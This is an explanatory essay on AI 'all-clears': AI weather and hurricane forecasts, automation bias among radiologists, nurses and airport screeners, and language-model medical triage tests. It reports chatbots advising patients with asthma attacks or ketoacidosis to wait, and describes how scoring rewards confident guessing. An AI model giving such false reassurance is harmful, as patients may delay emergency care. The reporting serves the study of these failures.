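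The heat records themselves are uncertain. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles lost much of their lead when they were scored against one of these reconstructions.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and found that they beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length, with mixed results for wind. But better scores on heat did not always mean fewer missed records. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. When a heat record did occur, its forecasts were slightly worse than the physics-based ones. But when the most extreme cold occurred, its error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2 therefore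 improved all-clears for cold more than all-clears for heat.

The paper also questions how much the earlier result proves. Suppose a forecaster predicts 38°C for many similar days, and their temperatures do average 38°C. The forecast is still 2 degrees too low on the days that reach 40°C and 4 degrees too low on those that reach 42°C. Errors that grow with the size of a record may therefore come from choosing only extreme days, and do not prove that AI fails with unfamiliar weather.

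The test also included only 28 heat records that beat the old record by more than two standard deviations, and some of these probably came from the same heatwave. A system that caught all 28 could still have a true miss rate of about 10 percent on such records.

### Taking the strongest hurricanes out of the training data

An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling a model's training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained an AI weather model on data with every hurricane stronger than category 2 removed. They then gave it conditions that would normally lead to a category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind. According to ForecastWatch's *AI Models Struggle with Extreme Weather Events*, the model always predicted a category 2.

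This test is stronger evidence of a problem with unfamiliar weather than the record-breaking days are, because the researchers knew exactly what was missing from the training data. It is also harsher than what most models will face. Real training data include category 5 hurricanes, and a local record may resemble weather the model has learned from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

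Under the fourth view, a system might not pass such a case on, because a category 2 forecast looks the same whether the storm is moderate or the model was never trained on a stronger one. The earlier safeguard of checking whether conditions lie within the system's data would help more here.

### Hurricanes the models had not seen

AI has done very well at predicting where real hurricanes will go. Google DeepMind's hurricane model had its first season in 2025, and Local10 News' *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* reports that it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts across nearly every forecast period in the Atlantic. The National Hurricane Center describes a smaller lead, with slightly better performance at short range. For Hurricane Melissa, that season's most damaging storm, NOAA ranks DeepMind's model best for track, level with or slightly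 ahead of the official forecast.

DeepMind's hurricane model kept its lead into a second, very different season. In 2026 the Atlantic was unusually quiet, while the eastern and central Pacific broke their combined record for storm activity, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). In September, Local10 News' *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that the model was ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans.

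Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the physics-based models had forecast a weaker storm making landfall farther west, towards Mississippi or Louisiana, and at least a day later than it did. Residents of Destin could have taken those forecasts as an all-clear. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location.

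*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using only storms from after each AI model's training period. For about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. The comparison excludes 12 other storms from that year because at least one model had too few forecasts that contained the storm. Forecasts that miss the storm matter most for an all-clear, and a smaller share of WeatherNext 2's forecasts did so. On average, 79 percent of its forecasts contained the storm, compared with 66 percent for the physics-based ensemble.

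Chalumeau and colleagues found that the AI models still tended to underestimate a storm's peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble came closer. An all-clear based on where the storm will go could therefore be sound even if one based on whether a roof will withstand the wind is not.

Training data seem to explain much of this weakness. In 2025, the European Centre's AI model was excellent at predicting hurricanes' tracks but had no skill at predicting their intensity. Local10 News attributes the poor intensity forecasts to the model's coarse training data, which make hurricanes look too weak. DeepMind added historical measurements of hurricane strength to its training data, and its model beat the official intensity forecasts for most periods.

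These results support the third view, but only for a particular model and danger. Even a model that is better on average can be worse on the rare cases that hurt people. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but not for storms that turned suddenly.

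A New York blizzard in February 2026 raised the same doubt. Claims Journal's *AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC’s Blizzard* reports that an American physics-based model had consistently predicted a major storm, while the AI models' forecasts were less certain. Many forecasters waited to warn of more than a foot of snow, partly because the physics-based model had a poor record and was alone in its forecast. It was right about New York, though it overstated the threat farther south. On the fourth view, when one model predicts danger and the others don't, no one should issue an all-clear until someone has looked into the disagreement.

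### Updates and new equipment

A system can also change while the danger stays the same. In September 2025, Google updated the software that tracks storms in DeepMind's forecasts, so that season's scores mix two versions. The update seems to have improved the forecasts, but an update can also make a system worse. For 2026, Google increased the maximum number of forecasts in the ensemble from 50 to 1,000. Part of the record that led people to rely on the model therefore comes from versions they no longer use.

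This makes a very low rate hard to show. The five sites in the British silent trial produced 12,422 clearances in a year, so they would need about two and a half years to collect 30,000. By then the company might well have replaced the version they were testing.

When a system is updated, testers can sometimes reuse the results of the old test. They can run the old and new versions on the same stored X-rays and check only those that the new version clears and the old one did not. If there are 300 of these, they need 300 new checks, because the old test already covered the other X-rays that the new version clears. This works only if the old test was sound.

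Testing with stored images doesn't work when the hospital buys a new scanner, since those images come from the old one. A loss of sensitivity can also be hard to detect from the number of cases flagged. The system that checked 10,000 storm-damaged buildings in the earlier example flagged 4,055 of them, including 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. If a new camera cut its sensitivity from 95 to 80 percent, the system would flag 4,040 buildings. Hardly anyone would notice a drop of 15, but false all-clears would rise from 5 to 20.

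New equipment therefore supports the first and fourth views only for a while. A hospital can have radiologists read every image from a new scanner until they have checked enough of the program's clearances, then let the program resume clearing high-confidence cases.

### Opponents who adapt

The rule of three holds only if future cases resemble the ones in the test, and an opponent can deliberately make them different. Suppose software recognises 999 of 1,000 ways to hide a weapon in a bag. Its sensitivity is 99.9 percent in a test where the hiding methods are picked at random. If a smuggler discovers the remaining way and uses it every time, the sensitivity against that smuggler is zero, and testing another 30,000 ordinary bags would not reveal the change.

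How long the original rate lasts depends on how easily opponents can practise. A smuggler who experiments at a real checkpoint risks arrest with each attempt, but one who obtains a copy of the software can try all 1,000 ways at home. An intruder can do the same by buying the scanner that a company uses to protect its network.

Deferring uncertain cases gives little protection against an adaptive opponent, who can look for an item that the software clears with confidence. The case for the first view is therefore strongest against such opponents, provided that the person does more than look at the same image. For example, airport staff can hand-search a random sample of cleared bags. Smugglers can't practise against a random choice, and the airport can also count how many of the searched bags were wrongly cleared.

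## Whether people catch a wrong all-clear

In a recent British experiment, mammogram readers working alone found 71 percent of the breast cancers that an AI program had missed, but only 39 percent when they could see its output. Suppose a hospital's program misses 5 percent of cancers, and a radiologist looks at every mammogram it clears. If the hospital assumes that radiologists search just as well after an all-clear as without one, it would expect them to find 71 percent of the missed cancers, and about 1.5 percent of all cancers to get past both. If they find only 39 percent, about 3 percent get past both, twice as many as the hospital expected.

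The first view depends on people catching the machine's mistakes, and automation bias makes them worse at it.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is relaxing when there is none. A screener who opens a bag because the scanner marked it is complying. An all-clear works through reliance, as when a screener lets a bag through because the scanner didn't mark it.

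Ideally, people's compliance with alarms would depend on the share of alarms that are real, and their reliance on silence would depend on the false omission rate, which is the share of silences that miss a real hazard. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found that false alarms changed participants' reliance as well as their compliance, although false alarms have no bearing on whether silence means safety.

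In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had a voice alarm that caught only 8 of the 40 failures. These students knew in advance that the alarm tended to miss failures, and they caught about 95 percent of those it missed.

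Another group's alarm caught every failure but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials that had no failure. Silence always meant there was no failure, so these students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even while their alarm was quiet, they steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge.

People can therefore catch a machine's misses if they expect many of them. But an alarm that misses 80 percent of failures is useless for giving all-clears, and a good alarm gives its users little reason to keep checking for failures themselves. Research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* suggests that people monitor a system less carefully when it is highly reliable. As an AI system improves, it gives fewer false all-clears, but the person checking it may catch a smaller share of them.

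### Why people miss rare dangers

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did.

This is partly because people give up sooner. After many pictures without a target, they learn to move on quickly, often before they would have found one. They also want stronger evidence before they report something. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in breasts with cancer as in healthy ones. If half of all exams show cancer, the shadow means a 91 percent chance of cancer. If only 1 exam in 200 does, it means a 5 percent chance. A reader who has seen that shadow turn out to be harmless many times may stop reporting it, even though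 a 5 percent risk of cancer is high enough to justify another test.

When an AI system sorts cases by risk, danger becomes rarer in the pile it clears and more common in the rest. In the Córdoba trial, about 1 in 47 of the women whose exams the program left to radiologists had a known cancer, while the exams it cleared included about one known cancer per 1,800. Someone reviewing only the cleared exams would also know that the program had rated them all low-risk. The two radiologists who found the 11 cancers in the cleared exams had read those exams mixed in with all the others and without the program's scores, so a reviewer of only the cleared exams might well find fewer.

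When AI clears some scans, the higher share of cancers among the rest could help the people who read them. Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that clearing half of a screening population would raise the share with cancer in the remaining half only from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. He wondered whether readers would behave as if it had risen much more.

### Mammogram readers and a silent AI

The British experiment directly tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten National Health Service breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, read the same ones with a commercial AI program that marked suspicious areas. A camera tracked their eyes both times.

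The researchers chose the cases so that the program was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them, raised false alarms in another 14, correctly marked the cancer in 26 and correctly marked nothing in 6.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, where the AI missed them (median reader) | 71 percent | 39 percent |
| Healthy women cleared, where the AI gave a false alarm (median reader) | 21 percent | 39 percent |

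Of the 14 cancers the program missed, a typical reader found 10 when working alone and 5 or 6 when using the program. The program's false alarms did much less harm. Readers correctly cleared more of the women it had wrongly flagged than they did without it, although AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they spent 34 seconds on exams with four or more marks and 25 seconds on exams with none.

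The readers also searched less. On the cancers the program missed, their eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. When the program gave a false alarm, each pause was slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Their eye movements did not change on cases the program got right. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and his co-authors attribute the missed cancers to reduced search. But a 6 percent drop in how often the eyes paused seems too small to explain why readers found little more than half as many cancers. They may also have looked at some of the tumours and judged them harmless because the program hadn't marked them.

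The experiment was small and used one company's program, which most of the readers had little experience with. The AI round always came second, so if readers had become less willing to recall women by then, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. But that wouldn't easily explain why their eye movements changed only on cases the program got wrong. The set was deliberately chosen so that the program missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so that proportion doesn't measure how often it misses them in practice.

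That last limitation helps reconcile the result with MASAI, the Swedish trial in which radiologists read every exam. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors, reports that screening sensitivity in MASAI was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Suppose a program misses 10 percent of cancers, and readers become 32 percentage points less likely to find those. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which readers make up for if they become about 4 points more likely to find the cancers the program marks. AI can therefore make screening safer overall while making radiologists a poor check on its mistakes.

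Dratsch and colleagues published an earlier experiment in 2023, which Sánchez also describes. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category of suspicion supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
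|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. The experiment covered wrong categories in general, not just false all-clears, and few real products would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

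Bad advice from people can have the same effect. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received identical wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Second readers who know that AI went first

It might not matter whether people know they are checking a machine or a colleague if they follow both equally readily. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI program or one of five radiologists read each case first. Four other radiologists then read every case and could see the first reader's marks. In a random half of cases, they knew whether those marks came from AI.

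The second readers corrected the AI's errors in 19.1 percent of readings when they knew it had gone first, and in 13.6 percent when they didn't. Both percentages are out of all the AI's readings, including the many it got right. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when AI had gone first.

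That extra scrutiny mostly removed false alarms. Across AI and human first readers, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49 percent) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38 percent). A second reader can check a false alarm by examining a particular spot, but has to search the whole image to find a missed cancer.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, which turned warnings into false all-clears. Partly as a result, adding a radiologist after the AI raised sensitivity only from 83.6 percent to 85.2 percent. Adding a second radiologist after a human first reader raised it from an average of 84.3 percent to 90.7 percent.

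The program's specificity was only 71.5 percent, so the second readers may have learned from its many false alarms to distrust its marks. The results might also differ in screening programmes where the second reader cannot see the first reading.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University found a similar weakness in hospital monitoring. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Some cases came with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, some with notes pointing out relevant data, some with both and some with neither.

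*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants told emergencies from other patients 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. At 100 percent worse, participants were no more worried about emergencies than about other patients, and beyond that they were more worried about the other patients.

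The AI did badly on some cases that participants handled easily without it, but its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those cases too. The notes did little to prevent this, even when their data contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared on the screen as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

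Most participants were students, and no real patient depended on their ratings. The harm such a tool would do in a hospital depends on how often it misleads. An average could hide that harm, because many small gains can outweigh a rare case in which everyone wrongly considers a patient safe.

### Airport screeners

A screener who dismisses a correct alarm gives a false all-clear. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes an experiment in which screeners looked for weapons and explosives in X-ray images of bags and decided whether each bag needed a hand search. Each screener used one of three versions of software that put red frames around possible explosives.

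| Version | Explosives it marked | Harmless bags it marked | Share of alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86 percent | 20 percent | about 30 percent | 28 percent |
| Fewer false alarms | 60 percent | 5 percent | about 50 percent | 48 percent |
| Active on a quarter of bags | 21 percent | 5 percent | about 30 percent | 32 percent |

The share of alarms the screeners acted on was about the same as the share that were real, and they acted on real alarms more often than false ones. But with the standard version of the software, they dismissed about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like a harmless lump of organic material. For bare explosives, the software and the screener together did worse than the software alone.

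The problem could be worse at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2 percent of the images screeners see contain explosives, and nearly all of those explosives are simulated for tests. At that rate, only 4 to 8 percent of the standard version's alarms would be correct.

An alarm can also draw attention away from a different danger. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 professional screeners who had to find bombs, guns and knives using software designed to detect only explosives. The wrong alarms were all on harmless bags for one group, and all on bags containing a gun or knife for a second group, with the software's frame around something else. A third group got a mixture.

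Screeners who saw misplaced alarms found knives about 8 percentage points less often. Only half the knife images in the second group and a quarter in the third had a misplaced alarm, so the effect on those images may have been larger. Perhaps screeners examined the framed object, decided it was harmless and stopped looking.

Both experiments also contain evidence that people can catch bombs the software misses. Bombs with wires and a detonator are easier to recognise than bare explosives, and CASRA's screeners found 79 to 88 percent of them, even with the version of the software that marked only 21 percent. In the later experiment, the software marked 75 percent of the bombs and the screeners found 90 to 93 percent. Even if they recognised every marked bomb, they must have found at least 60 percent of those the software missed.

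Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared two ways of using such software. In the first, screeners could dismiss an alarm after looking at the image. In the second, called automated decision, every bag with an alarm went to a further search. Screening with automated decision detected more explosives, with slightly more false alarms. Huegli and CASRA also recommend searching bags that set off an alarm, while screeners keep checking the images for other weapons and for bombs the software missed.

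This supports letting the software's warnings override people's judgments, but not letting the software clear bags alone. If people checked only the bags it flagged, nobody would look at the bags in which these screeners found so many bombs that the software had not marked.

### When human review adds little

The case for letting AI issue all-clears on its own is stronger where reviewers look at the same image, know what the AI concluded and almost never find anything. Their review takes time that they could spend on doubtful cases, and it can make the all-clear seem to have passed two independent checks. At the Lithuanian clinic that uses ChestLink, a radiologist signs each report after the examining doctor has acted on the program's result. If the all-clear were openly automatic and had a measured miss rate, the doctor would at least know that it came from the program alone and how often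 such results are wrong.

The case is weaker where people catch much of what the AI misses, as the screeners did with bombs. It also matters whether people keep their skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who look for precancerous bowel growths at four Polish centres. They found growths in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, but if lost skill was the cause, routine use of AI would gradually make people worse at catching its mistakes.

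To decide whether to keep a human reviewer, a hospital or airport needs to test the reviewer and the AI together on dangers the AI missed, and count how many the reviewer still catches.

### Remedies for over-reliance

The simplest remedy is for people to judge first. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's. If Taib's readers had done so and stuck to their findings, a typical one would have caught about 10 of the 14 missed cancers. In a study outside medicine, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), volunteers chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. They accepted wrong suggestions less often with designs that made them think before following the advice, including one in which they had to decide first. But they liked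 those designs least, and judging first also gives up most of the time that AI could save.

Readers might still abandon a correct suspicion once they see that the AI found nothing. A hospital could prevent this by hiding the AI's output until the reader has decided, then showing only its alarms on exams the reader cleared. The AI's output could then add a warning but never lead the reader to drop one. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement. Removing only the word "normal" from the screen isn't enough, because Taib's readers saw only marks, and an unmarked area still implied an all-clear.

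Taib's group suggests adjusting the program to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss its false alarms. They add that the adjustment should not increase the number of marks, which slow readers down. Those two aims conflict unless the program improves. The airport results also show that people who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether telling people a system's error rates helps. It seems to have helped Dixon's students, who knew that their alarm missed failures. But Huegli's screeners knew how often their software was wrong and that its alarms could be misplaced, and they still missed more knives. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

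People can use an error rate to decide how carefully to check, but not where to look. A very low rate may even give them a reason to check less. If the rate is high, someone needs to tell them, because they are unlikely to work it out for themselves. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an outside team tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The program had missed two-thirds of the cases, according to Sánchez, but clinicians who saw one patient at a time had no way to notice.

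Explanations can help with wrong alarms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, cut biased decisions among junior radiologists from 41.7 to 20.0 percent. The most experienced group was still misled in about one in six manipulated cases. When the AI gives an all-clear, there is no suspicious spot for a heatmap to highlight. A list of what the AI could not examine would probably be more useful, because the reviewer would know where to look.

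Airports already test screeners by projecting stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. CASRA says this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 percent, which should weaken the rare-target effect as well as measure how much screeners miss. To counter reliance on AI, the software would have to leave some of the inserted items unmarked. Otherwise, screeners would learn that every test item has a red frame. Dixon's experiment suggests that people who expect such misses look for them, but his students encountered 32 misses in 80 trials. None of these studies measured whether a few inserted misses a day would be enough.

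### People who cannot check

Radiologists and screeners can look at the image, but most people who act on an all-clear have nothing to examine, and much less research covers them. Drivers fall in between, because they can see the road. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watched road scenes with a warning system that sometimes missed hazards and sometimes sounded when there were none. They ignored the sounds whether or not the system was fairly reliable. That result may not apply to a patient whose only information is a letter with a normal scan result.

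The remedies for experts won't help such a patient much, because she can't read the mammogram before the AI does or interpret a heatmap. She may be able to get a second opinion, as the family doctors in the Singapore pilot can. She can also notice symptoms, so the letter should tell her to see a doctor about a new lump even though the scan was clear.

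## Whether language models can be trained to withhold an all-clear

When someone asks a chatbot whether a headache can wait until morning, the answer depends on how well they described the headache, whereas a patient told that her scan is normal can at least assume that a person or program examined it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor. People also ask chatbots about old leftovers, damaged wiring and approaching storms, but the most detailed tests cover medical questions.

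The language models behind these chatbots can say that they don't know, ask for a missing fact or send the person to a doctor instead of giving a verdict. It is hard to get them to do this when the risk is too high for an all-clear without also making them do it when the person is fine.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

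For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing the chatbot two days after its launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with measurements such as blood tests and one with only symptoms and history. They presented each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether a friend or relative had minimized the symptoms. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, and three physicians had decided beforehand which level was correct.

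Half the vignettes had two acceptable answers. The other half had only one, with these results:

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35 percent | – | 65 percent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77 percent | 1 percent | 22 percent |
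| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48 percent | 52 percent | – |

Advising someone in an emergency to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" is an all-clear, because it implies that they can safely wait. The chatbot gave this advice in every wrong emergency answer that the study quotes, and in several it also named the danger. In one, it identified probable early diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, then noted that the patient was alert and keeping fluids down, and advised waiting.

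The 52 percent comes from only two scenarios. The chatbot rated an asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with blood results, so measurements that seemed reassuring may have led to the low ratings. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a torn aorta. The chatbot got all 128 of those answers right. Across all six emergencies, it rated 17 percent of the answers too low.

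When a friend or relative minimised the symptoms, the effect on the chatbot's advice was significant only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those vignettes, the advice shifted in 13.3 percent of answers, compared with 3.3 percent when nobody minimised the symptoms. The published odds ratio of 11.7 is larger than the ratio of those percentages because it compares odds, and does so within each case. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that most shifts were towards less urgent care. But only about 3 of the 480 answers to these vignettes recommended less urgent care than the physicians accepted, so minimising the symptoms mostly moved the chatbot from one acceptable answer to another.

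OpenAI also designed the chatbot to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line, and people may take the absence of that message as reassurance. In one vignette, about a patient who had identified a suicide method, the message appeared in all 16 answers when laboratory values and vital signs were left out and in none when they were included.

### Criticism and a retest

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT (OPB, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The company has also said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer does not cover how the chatbot should respond when someone asks whether they can wait to seek care. However, one reviewer noted in the study's peer review file that OpenAI's press material described the tool as recommending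 "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which does include advice about waiting.

The prompts required the chatbot to rely only on the message and pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. The same reviewer objected that the 16 variations had little effect on the answers, so the study amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that real users would give less complete information, so the chatbot would probably do no better with them. That argument would be stronger if they had let the chatbot ask for the missing information.

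In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the original 60 vignettes to six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording of the message and the form of the answer, but not the medical facts. The table covers the four emergency vignettes used to calculate the 52 percent figure, without the 16 variations.

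| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One letter, with an explanation | 17 percent |
| Original wording | Free text | 35 percent |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50 percent |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21 percent |

All the low ratings in the third row came from answers that told the patient to get care the same day, which the AI judges scoring them put in the "24 to 48 hours" category. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

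The retest shows that 52 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't establish that chatbots are safe. When the six models had only symptoms and history, they usually rated the asthma attack below an emergency in every format. A physician who checked a sample of answers doubted that this patient needed an emergency department. If doctors disagree about which cases can wait, a developer has to settle that disagreement before training a model to recognize those cases.

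About 60 percent of the free-text answers were conditional. For example, a model might tell a diabetic patient to check their blood sugar and go to hospital if it was above a certain level. Such an answer resembles an all-clear that states what would revoke it. It can be good advice, but it works only if the patient can and does check their blood sugar.

### Lay people using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested language models with ordinary people asking the questions. They randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined being the patient in one of ten scenarios and chose among five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

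When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right option 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right option in fewer than 44.2 percent. They chose no better than the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate the problem's urgency.

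Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information that the model needed, and only 7 of those people supplied more later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

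OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that this study used an older version of ChatGPT. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenario, but without follow-up questions, no model can account for a symptom that the user leaves out.

### Why ordinary training favours a verdict

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student who is 10 percent sure should still guess, because the guess is worth 0.1 marks on average. The researchers examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to score well on such tests therefore teach them to guess. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models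 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Suppose a test asks whether something is safe, and the model estimates a 10 percent chance of danger. Under the usual marking, a correct answer earns one mark and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, so "safe" earns 0.9 marks on average and "dangerous" earns 0.1. "Safe" remains the best answer until the chance of danger reaches 50 percent, a threshold hardly anyone would accept for a gas leak or chest pain.

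Training on human preferences can make this worse. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that human raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to give confident answers.

However, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, points out that a model can abstain instead of guessing when it is uncertain. The scoring has to make abstaining worthwhile.

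### A score that rewards withholding

Suppose that a correct all-clear scores +1, a false one scores −k, and withholding scores 0. If the probability of danger is p, an all-clear scores on average

(1 − p) − kp = 1 − (1 + k)p

This is greater than 0, the score for withholding, when

p < 1/(1 + k)

The penalty therefore sets the clearance threshold. The table applies three penalties to a case with a 0.5 percent risk.

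| Penalty, k | Clearance threshold | Average score for clearing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 0.99 | Clear |
| 99 | 1 percent | 0.5 | Clear |
| 999 | 0.1 percent | −4 | Withhold |

This is the earlier formula, C/(C + L), with C equal to 1 and L equal to k. Kalai and colleagues propose the same kind of scoring for tests in general, with the required confidence stated in each question so that one model can learn to work at many thresholds. For example, the model might be told to answer only if it is more than 99 percent confident, and it would then lose 99 points for a wrong answer. A chatbot trained this way could be stricter about a suspected gas leak than about day-old soup.

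Withholding scores 0 in this scheme, so a model that withholds in a safe case misses the +1 for a correct all-clear. Without that +1, clearing would average −kp, which is negative whenever there is any risk, and the model would score best by never clearing anything. Developers could get the same threshold by scoring a correct all-clear 0 and deducting 1 point for withholding in a safe case.

A model could still learn never to clear anything if the penalty is large from the start. If 1 percent of the training cases are dangerous and the penalty k is 999, a model that can't yet tell safe cases from dangerous ones loses 9 points on average each time it gives an all-clear. It may stop giving all-clears before it has learned which cases are safe, and then it gets no rewards to learn from. Developers could avoid this by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the model improves.

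### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also learn to report how sure it is, which would suit people who want the risk rather than a verdict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward was

correct − (q − correct)²

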